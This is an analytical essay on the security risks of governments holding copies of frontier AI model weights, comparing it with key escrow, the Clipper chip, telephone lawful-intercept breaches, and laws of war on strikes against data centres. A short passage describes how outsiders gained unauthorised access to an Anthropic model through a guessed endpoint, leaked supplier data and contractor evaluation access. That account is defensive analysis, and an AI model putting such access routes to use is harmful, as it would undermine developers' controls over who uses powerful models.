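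Vetting is the government protection most likely to come with a government copy of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks can ever be good enough for SL5. They suggest a classified contract as one way to involve the government, and a company with such a contract may well be putting a copy of its model on a classified network. But they also mention information sharing and new legal authority, neither of which requires a second copy.

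### Where thieves can reach a copy

The number *g* combines several separate risks, and the first arises before the copy reaches the government. Nobody can download a model onto an air-gapped network, so someone has to carry the weights in. A blog post, *The classified frontier* (2026), describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos in May 2025 with o3's weights in locked metal briefcases and an armed escort, though a blog is weak evidence for the details. Thiergart and colleagues also prescribe encrypted physical media for large transfers. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, so the key needs at least as much protection in transit as the drive.

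A government that wants to stay up to date needs repeated deliveries of model weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists six versions of OpenAI's main model from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Each would have meant another delivery and another old version to look after.

Stored weights tend to be copied as administrators make backups and engineers set up test systems. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain*, a law firm's summary of RAND's work, lists extra copies that nobody properly monitors as a weakness. A stored copy may also become more valuable than the original. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a March 2026 plan to train copies of commercial models on classified data in accredited data centres. Until then, the models could read such data but not learn from it. Training on surveillance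 reports or battlefield assessments would put some of that intelligence into the weights, giving even a spy with no interest in AI a reason to steal them.

Encrypting stored weights does not fully protect them while they are in use, because the chips must decrypt them to calculate with them. According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial chip makers do not design their security features to stop physical attacks. An agency that buys the same chips has the same weakness, at least until there is hardware that keeps the weights secret even from whoever holds the machine. Guards and fences help, because a physical attacker must get near the chips, and a weapons laboratory is harder to enter than most commercial buildings.

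Administrators are already inside the security perimeter. The draft SL5 standard requires the highest of five tiers of vetting for anyone who enters the most sensitive areas unescorted, and it doesn't allow them to be there alone. A government could probably vet its administrators more thoroughly than a company could, but its copy adds a second group of people with privileged access, since the developer still needs all of its own administrators.

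Many of the people who work with a government copy may be contractors. Before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Claude reached classified networks through third-party providers, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* (February 2026). Contractors were also a weak point when outsiders gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that only selected companies were testing. Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the breach to a guess at the model's online location, information exposed in a breach at the data supplier Mercor, and the access that one member of the group had from contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group used Mythos but did not take its weights. Still, government testing also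 depends on giving evaluators access before release, and the episode shows how such access can spread to people the developer never approved.

Agencies may also pass a model on to one another. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes how Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built a shared language model without pooling their secret data. Each trained on its own data, and software then exchanged the updated weights, averaged them and sent the result back for the next round. A memorandum between the laboratories set out how to transfer the weights. The model, called Chandler, is the laboratories' own prototype, so they were free to share it. But if one of them received a commercial model for a particular job, it would already have a way to send the weights to the other two, and only the contract and its own rules would prevent it from doing so.

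A government that switches suppliers still has to get rid of its copy of the old model. In September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Someone has to find every drive, backup and modified version and wipe or destroy it, and a supplier that has just lost the contract may no longer have cleared staff on site to check.

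### An air-gapped copy against a commercial fleet

The developer's copy has most of these weaknesses too, often on a larger scale. RAND notes that customers expect a model to be online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate it. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. But even a single cloud company can run a model in many buildings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's description of its own security, which covers encryption and intrusion detection for the whole fleet of machines that train and run its models.

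Suppose, in the earlier model, that the developer's 20% risk comes from 20 sites, each with an independent risk of about 1.1%. Adding an equally safe government site would raise the total to only 20.9%. On these numbers, it looks inconsistent to worry about the government's copy but not about the data centres the developer adds every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends confining weights to a few locations, such as the data centre where the model was trained. Following that advice would restrict commercial deployment far more than it would restrict government custody.

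The comparison probably understates the risk of a government copy slightly. A developer's sites run much the same software under the same security team, so the 21st site would share most of its weaknesses with the other 20. A government site has different administrators and rules, and some foreign intelligence services will have been trying to break into the agency long before it had an AI model.

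A government copy on an air-gapped network could be much safer than one at an average commercial site. The network serves no customers over the internet, and its operators can put a physical limit on how fast data leaves the building, as the draft SL5 standard requires for the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, for example, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about six months.

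Attackers have crossed air gaps before, but doing so is expensive. Brundage cites reports that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, cost around a billion dollars. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the attackers SL5 should withstand have budgets of up to the same amount. An air gap should therefore keep out all but the strongest states, as long as no insider carries the weights out.

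The advantage shrinks as the military makes more use of the models. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told companies in February 2026 that he wanted their models at every classification level, The Decoder reported. Networks at different levels are separate by design, so several may need their own copy. The government could soon hold four or five copies, which by the earlier arithmetic would cancel the benefit of the added protection even at a risk of 3% each.

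### What past breaches suggest

Governments have lost secrets they tried hard to keep. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA, the agency that now decides which models count as covered frontier models. The following year, North Korean and Russian hackers reused one of the tools in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

In 2017 WikiLeaks published Vault 7, a collection of CIA hacking tools that one of the agency's programmers had taken from an internal network. The agency's own review estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and found that staff had shared administrator passwords.

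According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, China stole many of the designs for the F-35 fighter, although the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone.

These cases prove that *g* is above zero, but they cannot show whether it is 1% or 15%, and the argument depends on that difference. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many comparable secrets the government kept safe over the same years, and those do not make the news. Some thefts also stay hidden. The Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks published what they had, but a foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet. The CIA's reviewers admitted that if such a service had taken the agency's data, the agency might still not have known about the loss.

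Weights can also stay on one network, where most users only need the model's answers. By contrast, spies have to send hacking tools to their targets' machines, and thousands of engineers at many companies needed parts of the F-35's plans. The size of the weights makes them harder to steal over a slow connection, but the upper estimate for Vault 7 suggests that it may not stop an insider with hard drives.

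As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This makes the companies' record look better, but they have been guarding valuable weights for only a few years, and they too might miss a quiet theft. The same report mentions an intrusion into the email systems of Microsoft, which holds OpenAI's weights. The blogger Zvi's *AI #192* (October 2026) describes how friendly hackers testing Anthropic's defences got into its internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software.

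The two leaks of leading models that RAND mentions are more directly relevant, because both seem to have started with someone other than the developer. Meta was sending its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Mistral's chief executive blamed the other leak on an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer. These leaks are poor evidence about *g*, because a university researcher or a start-up's customer protects weights much less well than a nuclear weapons laboratory would. But they support the general claim that handing out copies creates risks the developer cannot control.

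### How quickly a stolen model loses value

So far the model has counted every theft as equally bad, but a stolen AI model gets less useful with time. Some developers publish their models' weights, and once one of these open models is as good as the stolen one, the thief gains little from the theft. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch measured the time back to the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher.

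The real lag is probably longer. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills, which an intelligence agency would care about most, at six to seven months in October 2026.

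This makes the date of the handover important. Suppose a model's value to a thief falls linearly to zero over the six months after its release, while the monthly risk of theft stays small and constant. A government copy that arrives after three months then carries a quarter of the expected loss of one that arrives on release day, because thieves have half as long to steal it and it is worth half as much on average. By contrast, if agencies receive the weights themselves under the June 2026 executive order, they will hold them even before the trusted partners do, when a theft would do the most damage. Giving evaluators a login instead of the weights would avoid that risk.

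The cost of running a stolen model may also make theft less attractive. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which companies stop spending more on training and improve their models by letting them compute for longer on each question. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold a year for a given level of performance. Using the stolen model at scale would cost far more than its training did. This would deter a criminal gang more than a state, which may already have the data centres needed to run it.

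Some copies keep their value longer. The Cipher Brief is most concerned with the theft of unreleased internal models, and comparisons between public models cannot show how far ahead those are. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. A rival that stole that company's model could use it to build the next one, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing.

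A government copy can also remain worth stealing after the commercial market has moved on, because military systems often stay in service much longer. If the Pentagon still relies on a two-year-old model, an adversary who has stolen the weights can search in private for inputs that make the model fail, then use them against the real system. Any intelligence data the model absorbed in training would also keep its value, even if better models were free to download.

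## What do the disputes over government access to encryption keys show?

The closest precedent in computing for a government copy of model weights is a dispute over encryption keys, which began in the 1990s and is still before a British court. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Police and intelligence agencies sometimes want to read this data, and one way to let them is key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of the key so that the government can obtain it. Exceptional access is the broader term for any means designed to let a government read encrypted data without the user's consent.

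### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. AT&T agreed to replace its original encryption with the chip, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the devices.

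Each chip encrypted calls with a strong cipher and an 80-bit session key, which the two telephones agreed on at the start of the call. It also had a permanent unit key of its own, and the government was to hold a copy of every unit key in escrow. Before two chips could talk, they had to send a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained:

- the serial number of the chip (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key (80 bits)
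- a checksum, which is a short number calculated from other data so that the receiver can detect a wrong or altered field (16 bits).

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all such chips. To listen to a call, the police would record it along with its access field and decrypt the field with the family key to get the serial number. They would send that number to two escrow agencies, each holding one share of the unit key. Combining the two shares produced the unit key, which decrypted the session key, which decrypted the call. In a well-made split, one share alone reveals nothing about the key, so a thief would have to steal from both agencies.

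The design also had to stop people from using the strong cipher without sending a usable access field, so the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field. But the chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not read the session key inside the field. It could test only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, fed made-up fields to a prototype card that the NSA had given him until one passed, which took about that many attempts. The receiving chip accepted the fake field, but the police could not use it. Blaze published the result in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994).

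AT&T disputed that the attack would work on its telephone. In an article archived by the EFF, a digital rights group, a company spokesman said that users could get at the access field on Blaze's card but not on the Clipper device. NIST (1994) said that the technology still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while keeping lawful wiretaps possible.

The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw Blaze found in Clipper let two people hide their conversation from the police, but would not let an outsider break anyone's conversation. The flaw threatened to make Clipper no more useful to the government than the encryption already on sale. It does not prove that escrow leaks secrets, though it is sometimes cited as proof. Still, an outsider with a sample card found a way around the NSA's design within about a year of the announcement, even though the NSA had more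 experience with ciphers than almost anyone.

Clipper would probably have failed even with a longer checksum. The AT&T device cost more than $1,000 when software was starting to encrypt data for almost nothing. Criminals had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the government had said it could decrypt, and other customers had to trust a secret cipher and an escrow database. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the system. The government's one strong source of leverage was US export law, which treated strong encryption as a munition but let manufacturers export the escrowed kind more freely. The government tried several successors under the name "key recovery", then gave up and relaxed the export rules around 2000.

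Few people bought the devices, so the government never had to guard a large collection of keys over a period of years. The episode therefore can't show how often attempts to steal them would have succeeded.

### The security case against exceptional access

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998, first published 1997) wrote the classic technical critique of government access to encryption keys, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*. They examined what any system providing such access would have to do, whatever its design, and found that most of the danger came from three government requirements: access had to be secret from the user, cover nearly all encryption, and be fast.

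US regulations at the time required a recovery agent to answer requests within two hours, around the clock. In that time its staff would have to check the identity of the officer, the court order and the target, then find the key and send it securely. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might make such requests. The two-hour deadline rules out keeping keys in a bank safe deposit box, as a business could do with a spare key for its own archive.

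The stored keys would also be a concentrated target, because stealing one recovery agent's key might open all of a company's data. That would justify a far more expensive attack than any single message would. Splitting the key lowers the risk but at least doubles the agent's costs, and someone still has to reassemble it quickly. Insiders could also misuse the keys. The key's owner has the most reason to notice misuse, but secret access removes this defence, one of the best against insiders, because the owner never learns that anyone has used the key.

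When American and British leaders renewed their demands, most of the same experts argued in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) that the risks had grown with the internet. Many products now had forward secrecy, which meant they negotiated a new key for each session and then deleted it so that an intruder could not read old messages. But escrow requires somebody to keep the ability to read them. Exceptional access would also require hundreds of thousands of software developers to add and test a new feature, which could interact with other features and create security holes.

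The 2015 paper also discussed which governments would get access, including whether a British company whose messaging application has users in China must give the Chinese police access as well. German and French organisations might refuse to use a system to which the US government held the keys, and a message between two countries might need keys in escrow with both governments. The paper described these conflicts of jurisdiction as perhaps the greatest obstacle to government access.

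### The officials' case

Governments usually start by pointing out that lawful search is an old and accepted power. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said he wanted a "front door" with court orders and clear rules. He argued that designing access in from the start would be safer than improvising it after a crime. David Cameron, then the British prime minister, said a country should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a signed warrant. The British government still argues this way. In a statement quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), it compares access to online data with a judge's power to authorise a search of a criminal's home or car.

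The critics of the 1990s deliberately left aside how much such access would help the police. Later evidence suggests that officials overestimated what they would lose without it. An FBI unit warned in 1992 that at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible within three years, and this did not happen. Blaze points out that of 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010, investigators met encryption in six, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. But this count leaves out wiretaps that investigators did not attempt because they expected encryption to defeat them. It also dates from before the most popular messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys.

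In *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a committee of the US National Academies tried to get past the stalemate by setting out eight questions for any exceptional access proposal, without endorsing or rejecting the idea. The questions included whether the proposal would provide access at the speed and scale that investigators want, how it would affect security and other countries, and who would oversee it. These questions were useful because, according to the 2015 paper, officials had never described their requirements in enough detail for anyone to test them.

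Some engineers did offer designs. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed a scheme for locked phones. Each phone would store its passcode in encrypted form, and only a key kept in the manufacturer's vault could decrypt it. Police with a warrant and the phone in hand could ask the company to decrypt the passcode, and unlocking the phone this way would permanently freeze it. A thief would need both the vault key and the physical phone, and nobody could use the scheme for mass surveillance. Ozzie reasoned that manufacturers could protect the vault key because they already protect the equally sensitive keys they use to sign software updates.

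Abelson and colleagues had raised difficulties with such arrangements three years earlier. A manufacturer would have to authenticate requests from thousands of police agencies around the world, and having the company hold the keys instead of the government would only shift the risk to the company. Companies do not always keep their signing keys safe either. Malware such as Stuxnet and Duqu 2 was signed with keys issued to legitimate firms.

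Two technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested in another 2018 proposal that a messaging service could silently add an investigator to a chat. This would need no escrowed key, but the service would have to deceive its users about who was in the chat.

### What happened when networks had access built in

Telephone networks have a longer record of lawful access than encrypted products, because many countries require carriers to build wiretapping capabilities into their networks. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the lawful interception functions in a Vodafone Greece switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. The functions came with the switch's software, but Vodafone had not bought the separate system for managing legal wiretaps, so it had no ordinary way to see that someone was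 using them.

This is the clearest case of an attacker using an access mechanism for its intended purpose. The problem extended beyond one machine. According to the 2015 paper, the NSA examined telephone switches built to meet government wiretapping rules and found security problems in every one that manufacturers had submitted.

The American case is larger but less clear. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, had reached the systems American carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. On 13 November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had broken into several carriers and stolen customers' call records. The hackers had also compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some of the information that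 law enforcement had requested under court orders.

That statement shows that the hackers obtained material connected with wiretaps, but not that they got in through the wiretap systems or used those systems to listen to calls. Carriers would be worth attacking for their call records alone. Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that lawful-access data attracts foreign spies, but weaker evidence that the access requirement made the break-in possible.

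Such data is attractive partly because it shows whom a government is watching. Chinese hackers who broke into Google's systems reached its database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which Chinese agents the United States had discovered. A month after confirming the Salt Typhoon thefts, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, the kind of product that exceptional access would weaken.

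### Britain's demand to Apple

According to press reports, the British Home Secretary served Apple with a technical capability notice in January 2025. Such a notice, issued under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, requires a company to maintain the technical means to comply with warrants. The Washington Post, as quoted in Reason's *Apple Takes U.K. to Court Over Demand To Weaken Encryption* (2025), reported that Apple had to create a way to retrieve anything that any user worldwide had uploaded to its cloud.

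The dispute concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional Apple feature that extends end-to-end encryption to device backups, photos, notes and other files. The keys stay on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the files even when a court orders it to. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. When the feature is off, Apple keeps the keys to those files and can hand over the data in response to a valid legal request, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. Apple said it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would.

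Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. American officials objected too, and President Trump compared the demand to what one hears about China, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September. Henrys writes in *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt to access encrypted user data* that the new notice did not apply to US users.

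The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers and that Britain may not order interception outside its territory.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, and rejected the argument that admitting this would harm national security. It did not decide whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). The judgment also cites a letter from two members of Congress, who said Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US vice president and attorney general about the matter but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. The British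 demand concerned what Apple must be able to do for every user the notice covers, unlike the FBI's court orders to unlock particular iPhones.

### How far the comparison holds for model weights

A copy of the weights is valuable in itself, whereas an escrowed key is valuable because it opens other people's data. Stealing weights is therefore simpler in one respect, since someone who stole Clipper's unit keys would still have had to record the calls. A stolen escrow key exposes the messages of everyone who relied on it, including old messages they can no longer protect, whereas a stolen model harms its developer first and then anyone the thief uses it against.

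The argument about speed is much weaker for weights. The police want a key within hours, but a government that wants a copy of a model only in case the developer collapses or refuses to supply it could leave the encrypted drives in a vault for months. Clipper's design would suit such a copy, because two agencies could each hold one share of the decryption key without needing a network to join the shares at two hours' notice. But analysts cannot use a model in a vault, and a copy in daily use, like the one at Los Alamos, loses much of this advantage over key escrow.

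The warnings about complexity do not apply well to a separate government copy. Exceptional access changes a product that millions of people use, so a mistake can expose them all. A government copy does not change the commercial service, and it involves a handful of custodians rather than 17,000 police agencies. The developer also knows the copy exists, although it may not see how officials use it.

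A permanent government connection to the developer's servers would be closer to the Greek case. If officials could use a special interface to reach the weights, or a version of the model without safeguards, an intruder could look for that interface too. So the encryption record is in some ways a stronger warning about standing remote access than about custody, even though remote access sounds more modest.

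The risk, though, depends on what the interface can reach. Apple had protected its users by not holding their keys, and the British demand would undo that protection. A developer has to hold its own model's weights, but it can run the model for officials and return only the answers without creating a new way to extract the weights.

The danger of creating a concentrated target is the lesson that applies most directly to model weights. A weights file is a far more compact target than a country's telephone calls, and by the earlier arithmetic, every added custodian gives thieves another chance to steal it. The wiretap cases also show that records of government use can be worth stealing. If an agency keeps logs of what its analysts ask a model, those logs could reveal to a foreign intelligence service what the agency knows and worries about. Forward secrecy suggests a partial remedy for both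 risks, because data that nobody keeps cannot leak later. An agency that needs the weights for a two-week test, for example, could destroy its copy when the test ends.

Access has also tended to spread beyond its first purpose. Clipper began as a voluntary scheme for telephones, but industry executives immediately worried that it would become compulsory. Within a few years, officials were describing a worldwide system for managing keys, though that expansion failed. The 1994 American law that requires carriers to support wiretaps applied at first to telephone companies, and regulators extended it to broadband and some internet calling in 2005. The uses of a general-purpose model could spread more easily, because an agency that receives a copy for testing can also use it to write software or sort intelligence reports, with no new engineering.

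A government may not need a precedent to demand exceptional access. The 2015 paper predicted that if one state obtained it, others would follow, but Britain made its demand although the United States had secured nothing comparable from Apple. American pressure seems to have narrowed the British order, and that pressure was easier to apply because Washington was not asking Apple for the same thing. A home government that held its own developers' weights could still object when another state asked for a copy, but it would have to argue that only the other state's custody was dangerous. Apple could respond to Britain by withdrawing one feature from one market, whereas a developer cannot withdraw so easily when the demand comes from the country where it keeps its staff and data centres.

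## Does state custody deter theft or turn the weights into a military target?

The risk model treated the chance of theft as fixed for each copy, but spies decide whether an attempt is worth making. Some may not try to steal the weights if the home government holds them. Others may see such weights as part of the country's military strength and try to destroy them rather than steal them.

Deterrence means making an action less attractive by adding a downside. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades attackers that they will probably fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades them that they will regret succeeding, for example because sanctions will follow. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to lead to escalation.

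### Denial, punishment and the nuclear laboratories

State custody contributes most directly to deterrence by denial, which means making theft so hard that adversaries don't attempt it. A foreign intelligence service may not try to steal a copy that it knows is on an air-gapped network behind military guards. But a spy who gives up on a copy at Los Alamos can still go after the developer's copy.

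Government laboratories also have a mixed record of keeping foreign states out. A report by the House Select Committee on China accuses the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear laboratories, of failing for decades to properly vet research collaborations with China. The department set up its research security office only in 2023. These failures involved collaborations, so they are weak evidence about how well the laboratories guard classified networks.

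Deterrence by punishment depends on more conditions. MIRI lists seven for successful deterrence, including a clear line that the other side knows about, a way to tell when someone has crossed it, and a credible will to respond. Government monitoring might catch thefts that a developer would miss, and a government may be more willing to respond when the victim is one of its own laboratories.

The strongest version of this argument is in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The laboratories keep their classified weapons systems on air-gapped networks, but they also have less restricted systems for training AI, preparing data and working with partners. Wentz argues that if AI companies share those systems, an intruder looking for commercial secrets may also find information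 related to nuclear weapons.

American officials might then not be able to tell what the intruder wanted. They could mistake a commercial theft for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and retaliate, when they would otherwise have responded mildly or not at all. A thief who foresees this has a reason to stay away. Wentz acknowledges that the same confusion makes escalation more likely if someone does break in.

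This is an uncomfortable way to protect model weights, because the deterrent and the danger both come from a possible misreading. A thief who doesn't realise how close the AI systems are to nuclear work will not be deterred, but may still provoke the response. Wentz also gives no example of a thief who was deterred this way.

He expects attackers to turn to the laboratories' partners when the laboratories themselves are well defended. The Trump administration has proposed an American Science Cloud to share the laboratories' data with universities and companies, and each new member would give intruders another way in. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has already used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data elsewhere.

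### How Washington answered the theft of its personnel files

States seldom use force against those who spy on their governments. In June 2015 US authorities revealed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. The breaches exposed the personal data of more than 22 million people, according to SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*.

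James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in the OPM hack. He also said that "you've got to salute the Chinese for what they did" and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same, according to C4ISRNET (2015). By late July the Obama administration had decided not to blame China publicly, partly because it did not want to reveal its evidence. It also appeared not to have retaliated directly or tried to corrupt or destroy the stolen files, according to Roll Call's *U.S. Likely Won’t Publicly Blame China for OPM Hack* (2015), citing the Washington Post. Officials considered the theft to be within the traditional limits of espionage.

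Some people in Washington wanted a firmer response to the OPM breach. The Pentagon had promised in April 2015 to retaliate against cyberattacks "of significant consequence". Clingendael's *Deterring cyber-espionage requires a more intelligent US approach* cites a New York Times report that officials thought this theft required retaliation. The law professor Goldsmith (2015), in *Why The Weak And Hesitant Response to the OPM Breach?*, called even the sanctions then under discussion mild for a breach of that size. The government may also have responded in secret. One official told reporters that it could impose sanctions without publicly linking them to the breach, then tell China privately what they were for.

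The US government complained much more openly about the theft of commercial secrets. *OPM and Where The Lines Are*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, contrasts Clapper's remarks with President Obama's public demand that China reject the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. This counts against the idea that state custody deters theft through the threat of punishment. Stealing weights from a company breaks a rule that Washington has publicly defended, while stealing them from an agency looks more like ordinary spying, which Washington also does.

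One case from 2015 is not enough to predict how a government would respond to the theft of a frontier model, which could matter far more to its security than personnel files. Officials could also treat the theft as commercial, because the weights would still belong to a company. But a spy planning such a theft would have good reason to doubt that the United States would respond with force, unless the break-in also involved nuclear systems.

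### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

An attacker who wants to destroy a model can bomb the building where it runs. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit commercial data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (AFP, *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war*, 2026). Millennium Post's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centres?* notes that it is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site.

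The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates cloud region. According to the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Kahn (2026) reported that banking and payment services failed. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, says the damaged sites were still not working normally eleven days later.

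Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard had struck the data centres to find out what part they played in the enemy's military and intelligence work, but Just Security could not see how a drone strike would reveal that. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. It suggests other motives, such as scaring investors away from the Gulf and disrupting daily life there.

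On 31 March Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other American companies as targets, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. Two days later the Revolutionary Guard claimed strikes on an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. According to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), the Guard said its aim this time was "disabling the terror machine" in response to the killing of Iranians. The Financial Times had separately reported a drone hit on Amazon's Bahrain site on 1 April.

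### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

In wartime, the law allows attacks only on military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, defines them with a two-part test:

1. The object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. "Purpose" here means intended future use.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

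Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law. Attacking an object is unlawful unless it meets both parts of the test. Even then, the attacker must take feasible precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

The test does not depend on who owns the building. The table applies it to three data centres that hold the same AI model.

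| Data centre | Effective contribution | Definite advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, with no military work | None | None | Civilian, so the law forbids the attack |
| Shared by civilian and military users | Yes, if armed forces use it in operations | Yes, if its loss would hinder those operations | The whole building can be a target, subject to the limits on civilian harm |
| Military, used for intelligence or planning | Yes | Usually | A target, normally with fewer civilian services at stake |

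A purely commercial data centre stays civilian even if its owner has military contracts, because a building becomes a military target only if it serves the armed forces itself. According to Just Security, a site also does not become a target merely because the Pentagon uses a model that a company finished training there last year. The site would be in more danger if it were updating the model for military use, or if there were plans to use the site for military purposes. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must presume the site is civilian.

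The Gulf strikes look unlawful on the public evidence, though nobody can be sure. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the Emirati sites were very probably purely civilian. Just Security reserves judgement because the public does not know who was using the sites. It adds that the United States generally requires cloud contractors to keep its data on American soil or on military premises.

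A shared data centre is much more exposed. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) said that, under the dominant legal view, the entire building can qualify as a military target once it makes an effective contribution to military action. AI can make that contribution large. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces find and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. If a frontier model did such work from a commercial site, servers handling bank payments in the same building would also be inside a lawful target.

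States disagree about whether an attacker must weigh damage to those civilian servers. The United States and Israel say it need not, because they treat a building as entirely military if its military and civilian parts cannot be separated. The International Committee of the Red Cross says it must. Under either view, the attacker need not weigh mere inconvenience, such as customers being unable to check their bank balances.

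Backups do little to protect the building. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says that an attacker must assess the military advantage without considering backups. Just Security, however, says that destroying one of several copies still brings a definite advantage, but a smaller one, which justifies less civilian harm.

A military data centre is the easiest kind to classify as a military target, although even then its use matters. A government computer that held only park rangers' personnel files would not qualify as one. Venado is at a nuclear weapons laboratory and does weapons research, so it would probably be a target in a major war with or without OpenAI's model.

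The law therefore somewhat supports a separate government copy. States must take feasible precautions to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, and moving military AI onto its own machines is one such precaution. South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents in a dedicated data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, the attack did not affect civilian services. If the Pentagon instead used a model through the developer's ordinary servers, it could turn those servers into a target. But a cloud company can run isolated machines for the military, so the government does not have to own or run them itself. Amazon already supplies the Pentagon with self-contained modular data centres.

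### Would rivals sabotage a state project?

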